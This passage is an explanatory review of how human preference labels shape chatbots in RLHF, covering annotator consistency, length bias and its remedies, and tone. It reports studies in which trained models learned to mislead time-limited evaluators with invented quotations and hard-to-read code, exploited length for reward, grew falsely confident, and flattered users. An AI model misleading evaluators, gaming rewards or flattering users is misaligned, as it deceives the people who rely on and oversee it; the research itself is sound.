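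To see whether this matters for training, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms annotator. They sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation in random groups of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers then simulated a small project by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful.

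Filtering out inconsistent annotators appears to have flipped the majority harm label on about 11% of prompts, rather than the 18.6% the paper reports. Using only consistent annotators flipped 17 of the 150 labels, and using only inconsistent ones flipped 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two.

### The best reply

The inconsistency ratio may penalise careful annotators, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that run from harmless to plainly harmful. Someone who rates a mild question about self-harm at 10 and a request for instructions at 90 is paying attention, but this wide spread counts as inconsistency, while rating every prompt about self-harm at 90 counts as consistent. This could also explain why the "consistent" half gave higher ratings, since people who judge by topic will give mild questions on alarming topics a high score. The pairs with equivalent wording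 avoid this problem and are better evidence, but there are only three of them.

Ratings are also harder to give consistently than comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues first asked annotators for scores from 1 to 10, but stopped partly because good annotators used the scale differently and their scores drifted as the model changed. Someone who gives the same greeting very different scores on different occasions might still choose it over a rude one every time.

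More importantly, guesses tend to cancel out. Suppose 90% of people with a real opinion prefer answer A, but 30% of all votes are coin flips. A then receives 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78% of the votes. In the formula from the first section, the gap between the two scores shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.3, but the reward model still ranks A first. When everyone guesses, the votes split evenly and the reward model learns that the answers are equally good, which may well be true.

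This only works if the errors have no consistent direction. If annotators who can't decide tend to pick the more confident answer, the reward model learns to reward confidence, and more votes of the same kind reinforce this. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent annotators err towards leniency about harm, but that finding depends on the doubtful ratio. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering or reweighting annotators this way produces a better reward model. Their case is fairly strong for numerical ratings of contested questions, but largely untested for everyday comparisons of two answers.

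### Choices without guidelines

HUMAINE, an ongoing study by Prolific, provides evidence about such everyday comparisons. Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human judgement is worth collecting.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a study in which participants in the UK and the US chat with two anonymous models side by side about any topic, with each message going to both models. After at least three turns, the participant compares the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and safety, then picks an overall winner or declares a tie. Participants earn £9 an hour. Prolific recruits them by age, ethnicity and political affiliation and adjusts the results to match census data. An automated monitor warns participants who type lazy messages and removes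 them after three warnings, which happened to fewer than 1.6%.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports that by June 2026 the study covered 51 models, 23,707 people and 50,769 decisive votes. These people judge answers to their own questions without a developer's guidelines, so their choices should mostly be preferences, judgements of quality or guesses.

In an earlier round with 28 models, participants declared a tie on 10% of the overall verdicts but on 65% of the verdicts about trust, ethics and safety. Without a tie option, they would have had to choose a model each time, and many would presumably have guessed or chosen the one they liked more in general.

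Prolific also tried to predict the overall winner from the text of the conversation. Its predictors used features such as length, which made little difference to who won, and flattery, which helped slightly, along with quality scores from a language model. They were right about 66% of the time, when a coin flip would be right 50% of the time. Several attempts to do better failed:

- A language model that read both conversations and predicted the winner gained about one point, even with access to the participant's past reasoning.
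- Statistical models that sorted participants into hidden groups with different tastes gained nothing.
- A language model proposed new features to explain the choices. They sounded plausible, but made predictions 1.4 points worse when Prolific tested them blind.

The predictors' ceiling of 66% could mean that about a third of the choices were obvious and the rest were random. It could also mean that people had firm reasons that the predictors failed to detect, such as whether the advice fitted their own circumstances. Prolific doesn't claim that the other third of choices are noise, because it has not yet asked the same people to repeat the same comparisons.

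The design probably lowers the figure too, since the matching algorithm favours pairs of models where the winner looks hard to predict. A single underlying factor explains 65% of the variation across the five ratings, which suggests that people mostly record one general impression, even when the form asks about four separate qualities. Prolific considers it meaningful that this number is almost the same as the ceiling, but the match looks like a coincidence, because a share of variance and a rate of correct predictions are different quantities.

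### How much demographics explain

Prolific found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1% of the variation in how much participants write in their optional comments, though its headline finding presents the figure as describing how individuals judge. It also found almost no link between demographics and the pattern of each person's votes, such as whether one model won on every quality or the person accepted a trade-off. Li and colleagues similarly found that demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits.

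Group averages still differ noticeably. Some models rank three to four places higher in one country than in the other. In the earlier round, Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55.

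These findings are compatible. If 52% of younger people and 48% of older people prefer a certain model, knowing a person's age barely helps to predict that person's vote. But across thousands of votes, a gap of four points can move the model past several close rivals. A developer who hires only young annotators may therefore end up with a somewhat different chatbot, but hiring a demographically balanced group won't explain why two particular annotators disagree.

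### Time limits

The time that annotators spend on a comparison varies widely. WebGPT's annotators had 10 minutes per comparison, which left time to check an answer's references before giving a verdict. In a preference study for *HumT DumT* (2025), a paper on human-like language in chatbots, participants completed five comparisons in about five minutes and had to spend at least 30 seconds on each. A minute is rarely enough time to check a fact, though it may be enough to judge tone.

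Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people with limited time can judge a model's output before and after this kind of training. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and experienced readers from Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

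| Task | Source of the reward in training | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model trained on judgements made without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Reward model trained on public votes from the website Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models were hardly better at the tasks, but their mistakes were much more convincing. With the first reward model, evaluators' verdicts on the reading task were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

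A passage had about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words, so most people could not have read it properly in three minutes. They had to rely on the model's argument, and training had made the model better at inventing quotations and statistics and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. In programming, it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to try.

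This is good evidence that approval and correctness can diverge, but it doesn't show that time pressure was the cause, because Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit. The first reward model had learned from unhurried judgements, so the effect doesn't require hurried training data. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, the model misled people far less often. The most likely explanation is that rewarding a model for any imperfect proxy for correctness encourages persuasive mistakes, and that short time limits make those mistakes harder to catch. If a developer collected more hurried comparisons of the trained model's answers, annotators would reward some of the same mistakes that had fooled them before.

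### Unclear instructions

Omissions from annotators' instructions can shape a model as much as the instructions themselves. Ziegler and colleagues told annotators to penalise summaries containing information that was not in the original text, but said nothing about copying. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the text. Annotators preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time.

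Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The model may have copied because that was the easiest and safest way to follow the rule on accuracy. But that doesn't explain why annotators preferred the copies to good summaries written by people. The researchers suspect that some annotators used copying as a quick test of accuracy, because spotting a familiar sentence takes much less time than checking a paraphrase. If so, the votes reflected this shortcut for applying the guidelines, and the model learned to copy.

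More detailed instructions don't obviously solve the problem. Nakano and colleagues gave WebGPT's annotators a ranked list of criteria, starting with whether the answer contained unsupported information and ending with how much of it was irrelevant. These annotators agreed about as often as InstructGPT's did, but the tasks differ too much for a fair test, and agreement might have been lower without the list. Ziegler and colleagues suggest changing the question instead, for example by asking annotators to describe a problem with a summary. Two people may disagree about which problem is worst and still accept that both are real.

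### Payment

An annotator paid a fixed sum per task can earn more by working faster, and shortcuts like checking for copying save time. Annotators' own accounts of time pressure suggest this concern is real. Nakano and colleagues paid WebGPT's annotators by the hour, which removes this incentive, and gave applicants a paid trial before hiring them.

There is little evidence, however, that better pay produces better labels. WebGPT combined hourly pay with highly educated annotators, a careful procedure and regular checks, so nobody can tell how much the pay contributed. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators in the reading task $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and the evaluators still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. This suggests that money can't make up for a lack of time or information, but the study had no comparison group without the bonus. A proper test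 would give the same comparisons to similar annotators under different pay schemes, which none of these projects did.

### Annotators who use chatbots

Another way to work faster is to let a chatbot do the task. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to summarise research abstracts, and estimated from their typing and the text of their summaries that 33–46% had used a language model.

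A follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), tested ways to discourage language model use among 720 people on Prolific. An estimated 27.6% used a model when the researchers did nothing to prevent it. When the researchers asked people not to and showed the abstract as an image so that its text couldn't be copied, the estimate was still 15.9%. Asking people afterwards was unreliable. Of 31 people for whom there was strong evidence of use, such as text from ChatGPT's interface left in the answer, only 11 admitted it.

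The machine-written summaries kept more of the abstracts' key terms than the human ones (40% against 31%), but they were much more similar to one another. A developer who buys demonstrations to teach a chatbot varied, human ways of writing could therefore receive competent text that sounds like an existing chatbot.

Both studies date from 2023 and concern writing, so they give little idea of how often annotators now use chatbots to compare answers. The temptation is greater for a comparison that takes 10 minutes by hand than for two short replies, which take no longer to read than to paste into a chatbot. An annotator who passes on a chatbot's verdict has recorded no preference, judgement or guess of their own, and the developer has unknowingly paid a person for AI feedback.

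## Why trained chatbots write long answers

Annotators' careless choices mostly cancel out in training unless they lean in the same direction. The best-documented shared leaning is towards longer answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) shows how two models respond when asked for the largest planet in the solar system, a question that needs only a one-word answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, answers "Jupiter". DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, adds four bullet points about the planet's size, mass, composition and Great Red Spot, then repeats that Jupiter is the largest.

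The usual explanation is *length bias*, a tendency to score longer answers higher even when they are no better. It combines three claims:

- Annotators somewhat prefer longer answers.
- The reward model exaggerates this preference.
- Reinforcement learning exploits the exaggeration, so the chatbot writes far longer answers than annotators asked for.

Each claim could be false while the others are true, and the evidence for them differs in strength.

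### Annotators' preference for length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the classic study, counted how often the preferred answer was the longer one in three public datasets of comparisons. It was longer in 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT and 59.6% in Stack, which pairs answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange and treats the one with more upvotes as the winner. The figure was 63.1% for RLCD, a set of conversations, but there a language model was told to write one good answer and one unhelpful one, and no person chose between them, so the figure reflects how the model writes rather than what people like.

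*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found a stronger tilt towards longer answers in OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The preferred answer was longer in 66% of the paper's test comparisons.

In the data where people chose between answers, they picked the longer one between 56% and 66% of the time. This preference is real but modest, and it doesn't show that people like length for its own sake, because longer answers tend to contain more information.

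### How the reward model exaggerates it

Chen and colleagues' ordinary reward model agreed with the annotators 86.8% of the time when they preferred the longer answer, but only 39.3% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. The model therefore picked the longer answer in about 78% of comparisons (0.66 × 86.8% + 0.34 × 60.7%), while the annotators picked it in 66%.

This is weaker evidence of exaggeration than it looks. A reward model that could compare answers only by length would be most accurate if it always scored the longer one higher. It would then pick the longer answer in 100% of comparisons, even if its scores correctly implied a 66% chance that annotators preferred it. Reinforcement learning uses the scores, so the size of the gap between them matters more than which answer scores higher.

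Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers to each question and measured the correlation between an answer's length and its reward score. On the WebGPT dataset, the correlation averaged 0.72, where 1 would mean that the score rises in a straight line with length. This is very high for a dataset in which the longer answer had been preferred only 55.7% of the time.

They also tracked each comparison through several rounds of training to see what the reward model was learning. On most comparisons, its predictions stayed close to even throughout. The comparisons on which it became confident were mostly ones where the longer answer had won, and its confident errors usually favoured the longer answer. This is probably because length is easy to detect and quality is hard to detect. A reward model can learn to measure length even if it can't identify why annotators preferred one explanation of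 inflation to another.

A more direct test is to change only an answer's length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they exaggerated one trait at a time, such as wordiness, jargon or vagueness. Three people judged each pair of answers, as did several models. The models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Averaged across all five traits, answers with more of a trait got slightly fewer human votes (a correlation of −0.12) but clearly more votes from a strong reward model (+0.36). These averages cover more than length, but they fit the claim that reward models treat surface traits as signs of quality where people don't.

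Length bias also depends on what the annotators were judging. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons about harmlessness, longer answers tended to score slightly lower (a correlation of about −0.3). A refusal is short and usually harmless. Reinforcement learning with this reward model did not lengthen the chatbot's answers, so the algorithm does not automatically produce long ones.

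### How reinforcement learning exploits it

Suppose annotators see a long and a short answer to the same prompt and pick the long one 60% of the time. A reward model that learns this perfectly, with no exaggeration, scores the long answer higher by

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.405.$$

Reinforcement learning then maximises the reward minus the KL penalty, which has weight $\beta$. The best possible chatbot under that objective has a known formula, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use as their starting point:

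$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In words, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With only two possible answers, the odds of the long one become

$$\text{new odds} = \text{starting odds} \times e^{0.405/\beta}.$$

If the fine-tuned model writes either answer equally often, the starting odds are 1 and the results are as follows.

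| KL weight $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Chatbot writes the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% of the time |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |
| 0.02 (the InstructGPT value) | over 600 million | practically always |

At a weight of 1, the chatbot reproduces the annotators' split. At a weight of 0.1, the formula raises their odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so the chatbot gives the longer answer about 98% of the time. The reward model in this example is perfectly accurate, so the chatbot can become much wordier than the annotators' votes would suggest even if the claim about exaggeration is false.

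When a reward model exaggerates annotators' preference for long answers, the error matters most if the fine-tuned model rarely writes them. Suppose annotators prefer the long answer 60% of the time, but the fine-tuned model writes it only 1% of the time. If the penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model has a weight of 0.1 and the reward model is accurate, the trained chatbot writes the long answer 37% of the time. If the reward model overestimates the preference at 70%, the chatbot writes it 98% of the time.

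The formula simplifies real training, where answers differ in many ways besides length, the reward model combines these differences into one score, and training usually stops before it reaches the optimum. Its prediction that a larger KL weight should give shorter answers can still be tested. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the weight from 0.04 to 0.12, average answers on WebGPT fell from 230 tokens to 120, but length barely changed on the other two datasets.

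The main experiment measured how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from longer answers. The researchers started with fine-tuned chatbots with 7 billion parameters, then trained a reward model and a chatbot, in that order, on each dataset.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer before reinforcement learning | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average answer afterwards | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
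| Share of the reward gain unrelated to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To get the third row, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only about 0.02 within bands, or 2% of the total, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. The 2% is somewhat uncertain because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. With the stronger KL penalty the lengths overlapped more and the figure was 15%, which is still low. Stack's figure was higher partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length.

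For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with a rule that rewarded the chatbot only for approaching a target length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. This chatbot beat the starting model about as often as the one trained with a reward model built from almost 20,000 human comparisons.

However, the win rates came from OpenAI's models, which the researchers prompted to act as 12 different annotators and choose between answers to 500 questions per dataset. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that such simulated judges may have a length bias of their own. Bharadwaj and colleagues later found that language models acting as judges differed from people most on length and vagueness.

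Still, length alone can't explain the judges' preferences. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, those answers averaged 141 tokens and had a win rate of only 48%. The chatbot trained on the length reward averaged 118 tokens and had a win rate of 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference. It discourages rambling and repetition, so the easiest remaining way to write a longer answer may be to describe things more fully.

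The experiment used small models from 2023, but newer models have the same problem. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward model doubled the average length of answers from Qwen3-8B, a recent Chinese model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a test of chat quality. An April survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common way models raise their reward without improving. Direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model, doesn't help much. Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT answers still grew from 100 to 164 tokens with this method.

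### Length that informs and length that pads

Longer answers may be better, in which case annotators are right to prefer them and the reward model should score them higher. Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice can be frozen, and annotators compare longer answers with a plain "Yes".

| Kind of length | Answer |
|---|---|
| Padding | Yes, you can absolutely freeze cooked rice! Freezing is a popular and convenient way to keep rice that you have already cooked, and many people find it useful to have some rice in the freezer for another day. |
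| Information | Yes. Cool it within an hour, because some bacteria survive cooking and multiply in warm rice. Freeze it in flat, sealed portions, which thaw evenly, and reheat each portion once, until it is steaming all the way through. |

Suppose a chatbot could answer a question with "Yes" or with either of two 38-word answers, one informative and one padded. Only the informative one gives an annotator a good reason to prefer it to "Yes", but if the annotator picks the long answer each time, both comparisons record the same result, a win for the longer answer.

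Singhal and colleagues' sample outputs include both longer answers that improved and longer answers that were padded. Before reinforcement learning, their WebGPT model answered that a strong magnet would separate paper cups from plastic cups. Afterwards it correctly answered iron nails and aluminium nails, and went through the other options one by one. But its answer to why adults don't roll out of bed grew from one sentence about muscle memory to seven sentences, including a remark that falling out could hurt and the conclusion that staying in bed is mostly "a matter of choice and comfort".

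Padding and useful detail are hard to separate, even deliberately. Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of a concise answer says that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The wordy version adds padding, but it also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and names jogging and cycling. Someone who prefers it may just want to know how much exercise to do.

Borisov and colleagues avoid this difficulty by testing chatbots only on prompts where extra text adds little, such as simple factual questions, requests for a single line of code, and messages too vague to answer. They wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each of 304 prompts and counted how many more characters each of 76 chatbots used. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the smallest excess, typically about 23 characters. OpenAI trained it with human feedback too, so the method doesn't have to produce long answers. Newer models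 tend to be wordier, but the link with release date is weak (a correlation of 0.21), and models of similar age differ enormously. The benchmark shows that chatbots write more than they need to, but it doesn't measure whether users mind.

The objection therefore explains much of the annotators' preference, and it means that shortening answers may also make them worse. But it doesn't explain why reward models favour wordy rewrites more than people do, or why a reward for length alone did as well as a learned reward.

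### Balancing the data

The simplest remedy is to balance the comparisons so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. Suppose the winner is about 20 tokens longer than the loser in 300 comparisons and about 20 tokens shorter in 200. Balancing discards 100 of the 300, and does the same for every other difference in length. A general preference for longer answers then no longer helps the reward model predict the winner.

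When Singhal and colleagues tried this, the results varied greatly between datasets. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had apparently learned very little without length as a cue. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the resulting chatbot wrote answers of 148 tokens instead of 257, and the simulated judges preferred them 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed.

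A different change to the data worked better on WebGPT. The researchers added comparisons in which a real answer to the question beats an answer to some other question. These make it easy for the reward model to learn to score content, though they don't target length. The correlation fell to 0.35 and accuracy rose slightly, to 62.5%. The chatbot's answers averaged 139 tokens, and the judges rated them about equal to the 230-token ones.

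### Penalising length

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and subtract something for every token. Lamparth and colleagues used

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100},$$

so with $\lambda = 8$, an extra 50 tokens cost 4 points of reward. The method is cheap and easy to adjust. It also treats padding and information identically, because the penalty depends only on the count.

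Singhal and colleagues found a similar penalty hard to use. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward did not rise during training. On RLCD, answers fell from 94 tokens to 72, but the simulated judges chose the shorter answers over the unpenalised ones only 44% of the time.

Lamparth and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters at three strengths of length penalty, four times each, and the training ran smoothly. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. Scores on a multiple-choice test of knowledge stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the penalty had worked. But accuracy on trivia questions without answer options fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. The same training without the penalty did not change accuracy or confidence.

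The researchers call this *reward bias substitution*. A reward model favours several surface traits at once, and when a developer penalises one, training shifts towards the others. A plausible explanation in this case is that hedges and qualifications take up words, so a chatbot that must be brief can drop them, and the reward model scores the blunter answer higher for sounding confident.

Most evaluations would miss a bias that a remedy had moved elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies for biases in preference training and found none that reported enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without moving it. Such evidence would have to come from testing the trained chatbot, including on traits the remedy did not target. Most researchers instead test the reward model on a fixed set of answers, where a successful remedy and a harmful one can look the same.

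### A separate output for length

Another approach lets the reward model learn the preference for length, but in a part that the developer can throw away. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, did this early on with two "experts", one for what people want and one that absorbs the length bias. ODIN is a simpler and better-known version. It works in three steps:

1. The reward model produces two numbers for each answer, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. Training on the comparisons uses their sum.
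2. An extra term in the loss, $|\rho(r^Q, L)| - \rho(r^L, L)$, pushes the two apart. Here $L$ is the answer's length and $\rho$ is correlation. The term is lowest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score follows it perfectly.
3. During reinforcement learning, the developer discards $r^L$ and rewards the chatbot for $r^Q$ alone.

ODIN nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Chen and colleagues also found that ODIN gave better answers at a given length than a length penalty did, and eight students who compared some of the outputs agreed.

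Even with ODIN, the reward model still favoured longer answers. When annotators had preferred the shorter answer, its choice matched theirs only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3%. By the same calculation as before, it picked the longer answer in about 73% of comparisons, more often than the annotators did. The correlation between length and reward can apparently vanish across answers to many different prompts while the model still favours longer answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues found a related problem with another remedy. It brought the overall correlation close to zero, but on one set of prompts it left four of five reward models favouring *shorter* answers to the same prompt.

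### Pairs that differ only in length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, try to teach the reward model the difference between length and content directly, with rewritten answers:

1. Take a comparison in which answer A is clearly longer than answer B and the reward model scores A higher.
2. Have a language model produce several versions of the answers that keep the content but change the length, for example a version of A that is only as long as B.
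3. Score the comparison again with these versions. If the preference flips more than half the time, A was probably ahead because of its length.
4. Add the shortened A and the original B to the training data, with B as the winner.
5. Add A and a version of A that is equally long but has worse content, with A as the winner.

Preferences flipped in 47% of the roughly 50,000 comparisons checked. A chatbot trained with the corrected reward model wrote answers that were 45% shorter. Its win rate against a reference model rose from 19.0% to 37.2% on a measure that adjusts for automatic judges' tendency to favour long answers. Without that adjustment, it rose only from 28.5% to 32.6%, which means much of the improvement came from no longer being marked down for length.

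The reward model itself improved less than this suggests. On comparisons where people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25%, well below chance, to 49%, about chance. Its average on a general test of reward models was 51%. The labels are also open to question, because Kim and colleagues replaced the original preference labels with ones based on a reward model's scores, and no person confirmed that B was better than the shortened A.

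### Letting the question decide

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that all uniform remedies share a mistake, because the right length depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants more text than someone who asks what makes garlic taste hot. Their reward model has separate quality and length scores, like ODIN's, but keeps both:

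$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r^L(x,y).$$

The weight $w(x)$ is a third output, computed from the prompt alone, and training sets it high for prompts where longer answers tend to win. Bu and colleagues compared this method with balancing and ODIN on WebGPT's data. GPT-4o judged the chatbots' answers against those of a chatbot with an uncorrected reward model.

| Reward model | Agrees with annotators | Average answer | Wins | Losses |
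|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 62.2% | 261 tokens | – | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 125 tokens | 25% | 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 206 tokens | 28% | 31% |
| Length weighted by question | 63.2% | 228 tokens | 37% | 28% |

Weighting by question is the only remedy in the table that improved both accuracy and the judged quality of the answers. It also shortened them the least, as one would expect if some of the length was useful. However, when the longer answer was the right choice, the reward model's error rate rose from 19% to 30%.

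ODIN looks considerably worse here than in its own paper, and it also did badly when Kim and colleagues rebuilt it on a smaller model. Both teams were promoting a rival method, so neither result is decisive, but the original result isn't decisive either. Bu and colleagues also report that models did not exploit length with every model and dataset they tried, so it makes sense for a developer to check for the problem before trying to fix it.

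*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* has perhaps the most encouraging result. Its method rescales rewards during reinforcement learning, and Qwen3-8B's score on the chat test rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while its average answer grew by only 7 tokens. Quality can evidently improve without much added length in at least some settings, although nobody has yet shown that the method avoids the kind of substitution that Lamparth and colleagues found.

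### Wordier answers no longer win

HUMAINE, Prolific's study of ordinary people's choices between two chatbots, suggests that the original preference for longer answers may have disappeared. After allowing for the general strength of the two models, Prolific estimated an odds ratio of 0.96 for one standard deviation of extra wordiness, which would lower an even chance of winning to 49%. This is a slight statistical disadvantage, but in practice wordiness makes almost no difference.

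Prolific also reports that only about 15% of winning answers were the wordier of the pair. This is much lower than 49%, and the two figures are compatible only if most pairs were about equally wordy by Prolific's measure.

One possible reason for the change is that people have grown tired of long answers. Participants complain about "walls of text", but they often choose those answers anyway for their content. Nobody has shown the same comparisons to people in 2021 and again in 2026, so there is no direct evidence that tastes have shifted.

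A fine-tuned model in 2023 might write 100 tokens and leave out something important, so a longer answer was often more complete. Current chatbots rarely stop too early, and extra words are more likely to be padding. Prolific finds that long answers still win when their length comes from being complete. It notes that Anthropic's Claude models dropped their padding within a generation and rose more than ten places, although their answers also became more substantial.

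The studies also used different measures. Singhal and colleagues counted tokens, whereas Prolific had a language model score each conversation for verbosity. Those scores barely correlate with how well the answer achieved the user's goal (−0.02), which suggests they mostly measure padding. WebGPT's criteria also ranked irrelevant material as the least important consideration, so annotators had little reason to mark answers down for padding, whereas HUMAINE's participants can mark them down for it as much as they like.

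The changes in the models and the test seem enough to explain the result without any change in people. The claims that longer answers tend to win and that padding doesn't help are compatible, and both were probably true in 2021. Having today's participants judge WebGPT's old comparisons, and counting tokens, would settle much of this.

A chatbot's training depends more on how the reward model scores answers than on what the public prefers, and reward models now vary a great deal. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. An older model recognised the correct solution 84% of the time when it was verbose but only about half the time when it was concise. Four newer models had the opposite tendency, with 75–85% accuracy when the correct solution was concise and 56–71% when it was verbose. Yet in a study from the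 same month, Qwen3-8B's answers doubled in length. Whether a chatbot learns to write long answers in 2026 seems to depend heavily on which reward model its developer uses.

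## Confidence, caution and flattery

Annotators' choices also affect a chatbot's tone, which is harder to measure than length. Most of the research concerns three parts of tone:

- *Confidence* is how sure the model sounds, whether or not it is right.
- *Caution* is how readily it declines a request or hedges its answer.
- *Flattery* is how much it pleases the user, by praising them or agreeing with them.

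Suppose a user's loaf hasn't risen, and the user asks whether leaving out the sugar was the cause.

| Manner | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | Probably not. Yeast can feed on the flour, so bread rises without sugar. Old yeast or a cold kitchen is a likelier cause. |
| Confident | No. Bread doesn't need sugar. Your yeast was dead, so buy a new packet. |
| Cautious | It's hard to say without seeing the recipe. Many things can stop bread from rising, so you may want to ask an experienced baker. |
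| Flattering | What a sharp observation! You clearly have a baker's instincts, and the missing sugar is very likely what went wrong. |

The confident answer is right about the sugar but presents a guess about the yeast as a fact. The cautious answer contains no errors but is nearly useless. The flattering answer is wrong, but an annotator who has never baked may well like it best.

### Finding out what annotators reward

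A researcher can label answers for a trait such as politeness and count how often the politer answer wins, but this only works for traits the researcher has thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that doesn't need a list of traits. They applied it to seven public preference datasets, leaving out questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics problems, because correctness might decide those votes. It works as follows:

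1. **Subtract one answer from the other.** An embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. Subtracting answer B's list from answer A's gives a record of how the two differ, though not one that a person can read.
2. **Break the difference into features.** A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. This one has 32 features for each dataset but can use only about four per pair of answers. The limit encourages features that each capture one recognisable difference, such as one answer refusing and the other not.
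3. **Describe the features in words.** For each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which it is especially strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. Another model uses the description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the labels don't match it well enough.
4. **Test whether the feature predicts the vote.** The researchers fit the regression

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell),$$

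where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the reward model's formula, $z$ is how much more of the feature A has than B, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The fitted numbers $\beta$ and $\gamma$ give the effects of the feature and of length, and $\alpha$ is a constant.

Refusals, for example, are usually short, so length bias could make them lose even if nobody minds being refused. Including the length term $\ell$ holds length constant, so $\beta$ reflects only the effect of the refusal itself.

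Movva and colleagues report each effect as the difference in win rate between answers that have more of a feature than their rival and answers that have less. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a difference of −31 points means that the one with more of the feature wins roughly 35% of the time and its rival 65%.

The features capture a good part of what drives the votes. About four features per pair predicted the votes with around two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Where annotators had explained their choices in writing, the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features 60% of the time, compared with 33% for a random set of inactive features.

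The method distinguishes a dataset's *measurable preferences*, the traits that vary between the two answers in a pair, from its *expressed preferences*, the traits that predict which answer annotators chose. If both answers to every question are equally cautious, no number of votes will show how much caution people want.

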